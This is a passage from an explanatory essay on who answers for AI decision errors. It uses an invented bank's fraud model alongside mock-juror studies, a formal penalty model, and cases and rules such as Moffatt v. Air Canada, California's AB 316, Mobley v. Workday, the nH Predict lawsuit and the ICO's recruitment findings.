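At the invented bank, an analyst has authority only over held payments, so she cannot answer for automatic declines or payments that go through without review. Her information is weaker than a lawyer's because she cannot look up in any database whether a payment is fraudulent, and even a phone call may not settle it.

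Time is the hardest condition to meet. With 4.8 minutes per alert, an analyst has time for only about 18 ten-minute calls a day. Her responsibility for a missed fraud therefore depends on the case:

- Suppose the screen showed that the recipient's account was one day old and that the customer had never sent so much money before. If the analyst released the payment after 20 seconds without reading this, she is at fault.
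- Suppose the records looked ordinary and only a call would have revealed the fraud. If she had already spent her 18 calls on payments that looked worse, she did what she could. The person who set her workload should then explain the loss.
- Suppose she had calls left and did not phone. This depends on whether the bank's procedure, or a clear warning sign, gave her a reason to phone this customer.

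The average of 4.8 minutes is not enough to decide any of these cases. The bank also needs to know what else was waiting when the alert arrived.

The conditions also limit what the reviewer answers for. The courts punished lawyers for failing to read the cases they cited, and a lawyer who reads them all and still loses has met that duty. Likewise, an analyst should answer for how she reviewed a payment, and for the result only if a proper review would have changed it. The bank still has its own duty, as a law firm does. In June 2026, for example, a New York appeal court fined a lawyer $8,000 for fake citations and his firm another $2,500 (Mealey's, *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions*, 2026).

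### How people assign blame

People do not always follow these conditions when they assign blame, even to themselves. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all.

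A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left participants six, four, two or one action, always including the correct one if there was one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. Participants did not shift the blame to the developer, whose responsibility they rated similarly in all groups. The single-action group also made better and faster decisions in the earlier rounds. Allowing two or four actions instead of six did not bring a significant improvement, so in this experiment the restriction improved safety only when it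 left people no real choice.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last round gives reason for caution, because people who had several buttons felt more responsible for the drone's crash than people who had one, even though no action could have saved it. A choice on the screen may be enough to make a reviewer feel responsible, even if it gives her no power over the result. But the participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and we can't infer from how responsible they felt what others would blame them for.

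AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a study of how mock jurors assign blame. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave each of 1,334 members of the public one of two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied what the jurors learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

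| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI took part | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

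The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but in the brain-bleed case jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the bleed than if no AI was used. This may be fair, because the alarm gave the radiologist a reason to look again, but the strength of that reason depends on how often the alarms are false. When jurors learned that half of the alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8%. In the cancer case, the same information made much less difference. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

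At the invented bank, 85% of the alerts are false. An analyst who has to defend releasing a fraudulent transaction should be able to cite that figure. Otherwise, she will appear to have ignored a reliable warning.

How a reviewer works also affects the blame. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 52.9% did so when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases, so the jurors gave credit for the extra effort. At the bank, if a second look took one minute per alert, each analyst would have time for 8 phone calls a day instead of 18.

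Doctors face similar judgements about their treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) showed 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians, a case in which a chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

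When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants rated the reasonableness of doctors who followed it at 5.45 on average, and of those who rejected it at 4.74. The German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who followed it and doctors who rejected it got statistically equivalent ratings. The American results match those of an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Following the AI never made a doctor look significantly less reasonable than rejecting it, and sometimes made the doctor look more reasonable. However, participants rated only a short description, while a real court would hear experts and arguments from both sides.

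### A formal model of how large a penalty can be

If blame makes people careful, larger penalties might make them more careful. Bauer's paper, published in September 2026, formally models how large a penalty courts will enforce when its purpose is to keep human oversight effective. In the model, a company promises the penalty to its client in a contract, and individual reviewers do not pay it.

Suppose a client buys work that an AI system produced, such as a reading of a medical scan, from a company that claims to have experts who can step in when the AI fails. The client cannot see whether this is true. The company can make its claim believable by promising to pay if the work fails, because a company without real experts would have to pay too often. But the client will not always be able to prove an error. If it can prove only half of them, the payment must be twice the loss to compensate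 the client on average. Bauer writes the smallest sufficient multiple of the loss as

m_crit = 1 / (θ₀ × (1 − ξκ))

Here θ₀ is the basic chance of proving an error. The term ξκ reduces that chance when the company checks the work with the same underlying AI model that produced it, because the check then repeats some of the mistakes made in the work. If θ₀ is 0.85 and ξκ is 0.4, the chance of proof is 0.51 and the multiple is 1.96. The company would have to promise about £196,000 against a possible loss of £100,000.

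Courts may refuse to enforce such a large sum. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that it protects. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest, but only if the penalty that companies expect courts to enforce is large enough to make the promise believable. The court then enforces the largest multiple that the law allows, which Bauer sets at 4 for England. Otherwise it awards only the actual loss, a multiple of 1. If companies currently expect a multiple of m, the average multiple that courts enforce is

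D(m) = 1 + 3F(m)

where F(m) is the share of cases in which m is enough. Companies then adjust their expectations to this new average. With Bauer's figures, a multiple of 2 is enough in 46% of cases, so the average rises to 2.38, then to 3.12, and eventually to 4. A multiple of 1.6 is enough in only about 8% of cases, so the average falls to 1.23 and then to 1, where no promise is believable. The dividing line is 1.77.

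A company's promise is also worth no more than the company can pay. Suppose insurers withdraw their cover and companies can pay only 1.5 times the value of the work. In Bauer's main example, expectations recover if the insurance returns after one period. If it stays away longer, they fall below the dividing line within three periods and do not recover even when the insurance returns.

These results depend on the assumption about courts, and Bauer knows of no judgment that supports it. Bauer chose the figures to fit legal sources and earlier papers rather than estimating them from data. A computer has checked part of the proof, but this cannot show that the assumptions are true. Companies might avoid the problem by writing the payment into the price, which courts do not review as a penalty. Bauer discloses a commercial interest as the head of a compliance advisory firm and the publisher of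 a book that draws on this work.

Even if its assumptions hold, the model does not support fining analysts. It leaves out how reviewers behave, so it cannot show whether a higher penalty makes them catch more errors or when it starts to do harm. At most, it gives a reason to make companies back their claims about human oversight with their own money.

### What a reviewer who fears blame will do

A simple calculation shows how blame could change an analyst's decisions. Suppose she expects k times as much blame for a missed fraud as for a wrongful refusal, and wants only to keep her expected blame low. If p is the chance that a payment is fraudulent, releasing it costs her p × k and refusing it costs her 1 − p. Refusing is safer for her whenever

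p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing a fraud and refusing a legitimate payment bring equal blame, the analyst refuses payments that are more than 50% likely to be fraudulent. If missing a fraud brings ten times as much blame as refusing a legitimate payment, she refuses any payment that is more than 9% likely to be fraudulent. The average held payment at the invented bank has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, so an analyst who knew nothing else about it would refuse it if missing a fraud brought more than about 5.7 times as much blame.

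If the bank traced every missed fraud to an analyst but only one in ten wrongful refusals, k would be 10 even if the official penalties were equal. If all twenty analysts then refused every flagged payment, they would stop the 60 frauds they now miss each day but also refuse another 1,530 legitimate payments, about 26 for each extra fraud stopped.

At the bank, an analyst who blocks every payment is also following the model, because analysts see only the payments that the software has flagged. In radiology, reporting everything and following the AI can differ, since a radiologist may also read scans that the AI has cleared. A radiologist who fears missing something that the AI caught has reason to accept its findings, whether it flags a scan or clears it. In the mock-juror study, jurors blamed radiologists much more for missing a bleed that the AI had found than for missing one that the AI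 had also missed. A radiologist who expects blame for any missed disease, whatever the AI found, might instead report every doubtful shadow and send many healthy patients for more tests.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Of these, 32.3% were concerned about their legal position when overriding the AI, and 30.8% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey did not measure whether they changed any diagnoses as a result.

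The invented bank already promises not to penalise an analyst who followed the procedure and missed a fraud. This lowers k, but on its own it could encourage analysts to go through the steps without thinking. The bank could therefore have a second analyst recheck a random tenth of each day's refusals. Rechecking these 41 payments would take a little over three hours and uncover about 17 wrongful refusals, if the second analyst judged every case correctly. An analyst who refused everything to protect herself would soon have to explain why.

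## The view that the companies behind the model answer for the result

Supporters of this view hold that companies should answer for all 630 of the invented bank's daily errors. Under the rival view, that only reviewers answer for wrong decisions, nobody would answer for 400 of those errors, because no analyst sees the payments. Supporters disagree about which company should answer, because the bank runs the system but the provider built the model.

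### The case for the deployer

The bank chose to buy this model. Its managers set the thresholds, decided how many analysts to employ and chose to cancel any held payment that nobody reviews in time. They can change all of this next week, whereas an analyst can change the outcome of only one payment at a time.

The bank also saves the wages of five analysts by letting the software decline 500 payments a day on its own. The harm falls on the 100 customers a day whose legitimate payments the software declines. It is fair that the company that keeps the saving should answer for that harm.

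This view is also practical, because the customer has an account with the bank and usually cannot know who built the model or whether an analyst looked at her payment. If she had to find out whose mistake it was before she could complain, few complaints would get far.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian dispute over a chatbot's answer shows how this reasoning works. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reductions after a trip.

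Moffatt bought one-way flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $794.98 and $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November, within the 90 days. In February 2023 another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot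 was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but never supplied them.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proven and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

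He found it enough that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he did not look for an employee who was at fault. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the airline barely argued its case. It sent an employee to represent it and gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a negligence case even if one answer was wrong.

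### The defence that California has barred

California's *AB 316* (2025) has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. When the state Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in June 2025, it found no example of a defendant winning with such a defence, but named the airline as one that had tried. The committee quoted a BBC report that presented "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, although the phrase is Rivers's summary.

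California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing, so it covers both providers and deployers. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still use any other defence, including evidence that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and may present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

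The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that AB 316 would stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence companies could still use, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The person suing must still prove every part of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

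Suppose the invented bank operated in California and a customer sued over a declined payment. AB 316 would bar the bank from arguing that the model had taught itself to distrust her builder. The bank could still argue that the decline was reasonable, that she would have missed her deadline anyway, or that the provider had supplied a faulty update. The law would also let it blame one of its analysts, because an analyst is a person. This would rarely help the bank against the customer, since employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work, but AB 316 does not stop a company from publicly using its reviewer as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

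### The case for the provider

A deployer can choose when to use a model but usually has little influence on how it works. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites an American healthcare algorithm of a kind that affects about 200 million people a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a substitute for health needs, so the algorithm gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. A hospital that bought it might have seen plausible scores for years without noticing the problem.

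The provider of the fraud model likewise chose the training data and decided which errors the model should avoid most. The bank can test the scores but does not have the training data. If the model is wrong about a certain kind of payment, every bank that uses it will make the same mistake, and only the provider can correct it for all of them.

The provider also decides what to tell the bank. Suppose its tests showed that version 4 scores first payments to a new recipient too high. If the provider warned the bank, the head of fraud operations could send those payments to an analyst, and she would have to explain herself if she did not. She would have no reason to act without that warning.

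Hilbert recounts that American courts have held manufacturers responsible for foreseeable dangers in their products since at least a 1916 case about a defective wooden car wheel. Companies further back in the supply chain may also be responsible. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, Google remained a defendant even though it did not run the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

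The provider does not control how its customers use the model, which weakens the case against the provider. The fraud model's provider did not tell the bank to decline payments at a score of 0.95 without review. Another bank could use the same scores only to rank payments for its analysts, and would then automatically decline fewer legitimate payments.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of provider liability is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software, including tools that compare applicants with job openings. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after employers that used these tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He claims the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says the tools consider only qualifications.

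In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let Mobley argue that it was an "agent" of the employers. She reasoned that, if his allegations were true, the employers had handed over to Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet or an email program, to which nobody delegates that job. She also noted that one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. The law firm Seyfarth, in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), cautioned that such a quick rejection might only mean that the software had applied an employer's fixed minimum requirement.

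Lin gave an example of what could happen if providers did not count as agents. A software company might secretly design a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Workday later argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this argument too in June 2026. An agent is directly liable for its own part in the activity the law regulates, so a provider could be liable even if the employer was not.

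The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to approve classes that could include millions of people. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so one court can decide for everyone whether it disadvantaged certain groups.

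Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer switches on and configures the tools, and that no evidence shows the tools scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that had not.

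The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday is liable. Lin has only let the claim go ahead, on the theory that Workday was the agent, so Hilbert is wrong to say that a company "was held liable" as a principal. A win for Workday in March would not settle whether a provider answers for its model either. The applicants could still sue individually, but few people would pay for a lawyer and a statistician to contest one rejected application.

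### European product liability

The European Union addresses providers' liability through its law on defective products. Member states must bring *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. According to DataGuidance, the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers.

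An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Both the maker of the whole product and the maker of the defective component are liable.

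A patient could hardly prove a defect in a medical AI model without information from the company that built it. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. As Bauer notes, courts may also presume a defect or its role in the harm, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

However, the directive would do little for the invented bank's customers. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but it does not cover purely financial losses, such as a late fee after a declined payment.

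The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. It dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer knows of no planned successor. A customer with a financial loss therefore depends mostly on national law and her contract with the bank.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

The contract between the bank and the provider can settle who ultimately pays. The provider might promise that legitimate payments will make up at most 25% of those scored 0.95 or above, and agree to reimburse the bank for the compensation it pays if the share is higher. The bank can also ask for test results, advance notice of updates and a prompt warning about any new weakness. These terms may matter more than reimbursement because they let the bank prevent some of the harm.

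The customer did not sign this contract, so it cannot take away her claim against the bank. The bank still has duties to its regulator and must still explain the decline, whatever the provider has agreed to pay. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies cannot use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, though they can divide the cost among themselves.

The contract may also cap the reimbursement. Suppose a faulty update makes the software decline 50,000 legitimate payments, and the bank owes each customer £20, or £1 million in total. If the cap is £400,000, the bank must pay the other £600,000. Insurance may not cover the difference. Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which leaves providers of such systems to fund the reimbursements they promise from their own capital.

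A contract is poor evidence of who was at fault. A small bank may have to accept a large provider's standard terms, including a low cap on the provider's liability, even for errors that only the provider could have prevented.

### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to examine both companies' choices together. Someone must choose an objective before a machine-learning system can learn anything. Others then choose its training data, decide where to use it, give it instructions and watch over its results. He calls these layers 0 to 4. Even if nobody intended a particular harmful output, people's choices at each layer shaped it.

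He then asks three questions about each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the choice was the person's or company's own. The second, causation, is whether the choice contributed to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced it. The third, apportionment, is how large each party's share of the fault is. That share grows with how specifically the party intended the output and how much it knew, or should have known, about the risk.

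Suppose a customer of the invented bank sends £1,200 to a builder she has never paid before. The payment scores 0.96 and the software declines it. She appeals and the bank lets the payment through the next day, but the builder charges her £40 for paying late. The choices at each layer might look like this:

| Layer | Choice that contributed to the decline | Who made it | What would make it a fault |
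|---|---|---|---|
| 0: objective | Training treated a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a false alarm | Provider | It did not tell the bank |
| 1: training | The data included few genuine first payments to builders | Provider | Ordinary tests would have revealed the weakness |
| 2: deployment | The software declines payments at 0.95 without a review | Head of fraud operations | She knew that such payments often score too high and could have had them reviewed |
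| 3: use | None: the customer entered the correct details | Customer | Nothing in this case |
| 4: care afterwards | The bank left the rule in place after a month of similar complaints | Head of fraud operations | She had seen the complaints or should have |

Layer 3 is almost empty because a fraud model takes no instructions from the customer. Hilbert designed it with prompts in mind, so it is more useful for chatbots.

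The bank is in a weak position on causation. It knows that some of its automatic declines are mistakes, so it could foresee this kind of error. It could realistically have had an analyst review the payment, and since analysts release 90% of the legitimate payments they see, a review would probably have prevented this decline. The provider contributed only if different training would have given the payment a lower score, which the customer cannot show. Hilbert's remedy is to presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm and let the company prove that it took enough care.

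The bank's choice was also more specific. The provider built a model that would give some legitimate payments high scores, but the bank decided exactly what would happen to a payment with a score of 0.96. By Hilbert's standard, this suggests that the bank bears a larger share of the fault, unless the provider hid a weakness it knew about.

The framework is good at finding choices that people would otherwise overlook, such as the relative weight of the two errors in training. But the choices made at each layer are not necessarily faults, and Hilbert relies on existing law for the standards in the last column. He also accepts that it is hard to divide liability when several companies contributed. One of his models is the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, which puts the burden of proof on the polluters. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue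 AI* points out that one party may even have to pay the whole bill under that law if nobody can separate the contributions. A similar rule would let the customer collect her £40 from the bank and leave the two companies to argue about the rest.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because they know how the machine will behave and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, and its makers cannot, even in principle, predict all its later behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

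Suppose the fraud model updated itself every night. After a gang used accounts in one small town, the model might start giving high fraud scores to every payment to that town. No developer wrote that rule, and no manager approved it. If the bank had tested and monitored the model as carefully as anyone could expect, it might be impossible to name a person at fault for the first day's wrongful declines.

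Hilbert answers that a company need not foresee the particular output if it could foresee that kind of output and chose to run the risk. The bank could not predict that its model would be biased against one town, but it knew that the model would sometimes decline legitimate payments for bad reasons. An article on Philosophy News similarly argues that businesses in general already know that AI models often fail when conditions differ from the training data, so they have a duty to watch for such failures and respond to them.

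The law can also make an organisation pay even if none of its people did anything wrong. The keeper of a wild animal, for example, is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Payment may not even require agreement on the cause. The American vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, and Hilbert notes that in these the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

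This reply is convincing for compensation and for the duty to explain and correct the result. The customer whose payment failed mostly needs the payment to go through, an explanation and her money back, and the bank can provide all three without first finding a guilty employee. The reply does not fully answer Matthias, who was also concerned with moral blame, because paying compensation does not make an unpredictable error somebody's wrongdoing.

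The gap is also narrower than it appears, because the hypothetical bank's model stays the same between versions and the provider can test each version before release. If a bank lets its model change every night without testing it, its managers have chosen to make the errors harder to predict and should answer for that choice.

### Careless reviewers

One objection is that if the company always pays, a reviewer can be careless without consequences for herself. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, therefore requires every AI output to have a named human owner. It warns that if only a process is accountable, nobody has enough reason to keep checking carefully. The owner need not examine each output personally, but must at least make sure that the monitoring works.

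The usual reply is that a company that has to pay will discipline its own staff, and can do so better than a court because it has the logs. The bank can see that one analyst released a suspicious payment after 20 seconds, while another had used up her phone calls on worse cases. It can retrain the first analyst, take her off the work or dismiss her if she continues, and leave the second alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails* recommends recording who bypasses a safeguard, when and why, and linking bonuses to safe use as well as speed.

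Making the company answer for the result works only if carelessness costs it more than checking would. A second check of all 410 daily refusals would take about four more analysts, or £820 a day if an analyst costs £200. Suppose each of the 170 wrongful refusals costs the customer £20 on average, but only one in a hundred leads to £250 in compensation. Customers then lose £3,400 a day and the bank pays out £425, so the bank saves money by not checking.

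The bank would have a financial reason to find its careless analysts if it had to pay every affected customer the £20, whether or not she complained. A regulator could also require the bank to recheck a sample of refusals.

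## Does the model advise or decide? Why calling it a tool hides the answer

Nobody can say whether the reviewer or the company should answer for a wrong decision until they know who decided what. This is hard to find out if the organisation has only ever described its model as a tool. Suppose the invented bank had never written an accountability boundary, and its only description of the model was "an AI tool that helps analysts spot fraud", on its website. The customer whose payment to her builder scored 0.96 then complains about the £40 that the decline cost her.

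### How everyone can truthfully deny deciding

The bank's investigator starts with the model, which gave a legitimate payment a score of 0.96. Whether that was an error depends on what the provider meant by the score. If it was meant only to rank payments, and about one in five of those at 0.95 or above is legitimate, the model did what the provider promised. If it was meant as a verdict on each payment, the model got this one wrong. The description "helps analysts spot fraud" fits either reading, so nobody can say whether the model made an error.

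The investigator then asks who chose to decline payments at 0.95. Perhaps the software came with that setting, the engineer who installed it left it alone, and three successive heads of fraud operations assumed somebody had approved it. Any of them could have changed it, but doing so was nobody's job. The default action can come about in the same way. For example, held payments might expire after a day only because a programmer had to enter some number.

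Judging the reviewers is just as hard. Suppose an analyst refused another customer's held payment after 20 seconds. If the bank requires analysts to check the recipient's account and the customer's past payments, it can use its logs to show that she opened neither. Without such a rule, she can reply that nobody ever asked her to do more than glance at the score.

Everyone can now truthfully say that they did not decide to stop the builder's payment:

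- The provider supplied a score and has never declined a payment.
- The engineer installed the software with the settings it came with.
- The head of fraud operations never saw the payment.
- The analysts never saw it either, and in other cases they only confirm what the system has already stopped.

These statements can all be true because several people each made only part of the decision. Someone may still be at fault, but the investigator has no record of who was supposed to set, check or question the 0.95.

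The description matters little to the customer's claim for £40, because that claim is against the bank in any case. But the bank will not know what to repair, so her next payment to the builder may fail too. In some countries, her legal rights also depend on whether a person took part in the decision.

### What the word "tool" gets right

People who insist on calling AI a tool rightly want to stop others from blaming the software. Air Canada in effect blamed its chatbot, and some managers in the Boston University study shifted accountability to an AI system that the researchers called an employee. The word "tool" is a reminder that people built the software and chose to use it.

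Calling software a tool implies only that people should answer for it, and leaves open what the software decided. A calculator and an automatic ticket barrier are both tools. The calculator gives a number to someone who decides what to do with it, while the barrier turns a passenger away with no employee present. Nobody would blame the barrier, but it does more than advise the staff. The invented bank's software does both kinds of work, and the bank could still call it a tool if it also stated which payments the software holds for an analyst and which it declines by itself.

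### The nH Predict lawsuit

An American lawsuit about care for older patients depends on whether a tool advised or decided. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth Group, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the American public health insurance for older people. The families allege that the insurer used software called nH Predict to override physicians and wrongly refuse to pay for care. The software, from the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth, projects how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

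*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, denied this. The spokesperson told Becker's that nH Predict is "a guide" to the help a patient may need and that the company does not use it for coverage decisions. Those decisions, the spokesperson said, follow the public programme's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

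Internal documents reported by the news organisation STAT suggest the guide had more force. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee who had to meet that goal for every patient could not add even one day to such a stay, but if the goal applied only to the average, she could give one patient more days by giving another fewer.

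The insurer's plan documents also said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but allowed the families to argue that the insurer had broken this promise. If the documents had mentioned only "tools that support care", the families would have had much less to sue over.

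In August 2025 the insurer asked the court to consider first a narrower question, whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the patients named in the lawsuit. The court refused to split the case. The insurer's wording would have left out the possibility that a physician signed every refusal but always followed the projected date, because she had no time to read the file or feared a poor performance review.

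In March 2026 the same court ordered the insurer to hand over documents about the software's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The insurer had objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but the court left that question for later. The insurer must also hand over records of staff training, of the performance reviews and pay of care coordinators and medical directors, and of its internal AI review board. The court did not give the families the source code, data or rules behind the projections, so they can investigate how employees used the projections but will find it harder to test their accuracy.

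The insurer says thousands of current and former employees helped issue the notices that end coverage. It can probably name a person for each refusal, but naming someone does not show whether that person was free to choose a different date.

The court also cited an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This makes the families' account more plausible, but the insurer adopted the software together with another company's services, so we cannot tell from the increase which of the two caused it.

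No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action on behalf of other patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the insurer was also trying to add a late "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from changing a price that a regulator has approved. The families oppose this in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The dispute concerns their claim that they overpaid for their insurance and doesn't affect the question of who made the decisions.

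### Employers who thought their software only gave advice

An organisation can also misdescribe its software without meaning to. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence they provided indicated that it often made the decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*.

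The software typically gave each applicant a suitability score, and a hiring manager then chose who would go on to the next stage. The ICO describes an employer whose software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked to reject them. Within one recruitment round, a person may therefore have chosen the successful applicants while the software rejected the others.

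Working this way saves managers time. In one example in the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. A manager who spent five minutes on each would need almost 21 weeks of full-time work. The employer bought the software to avoid that work, but if it saves all of that time, it cannot easily claim that a person considered every applicant.

Employers who mistakenly thought their software did not make decisions had not set up the legal safeguards for automated decisions. They also did not fully tell applicants how the software worked or what its use might mean for them, though many had a general procedure for challenging a rejection.

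The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that these findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit. The ICO does not name the employers or give exact numbers, and did not examine whether the software had harmed any applicants. The report is therefore good evidence that employers make this mistake, but it cannot show how common the mistake is in Britain. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% reported fully automated rejections.

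### The European test: how strongly the organisation relies on the score

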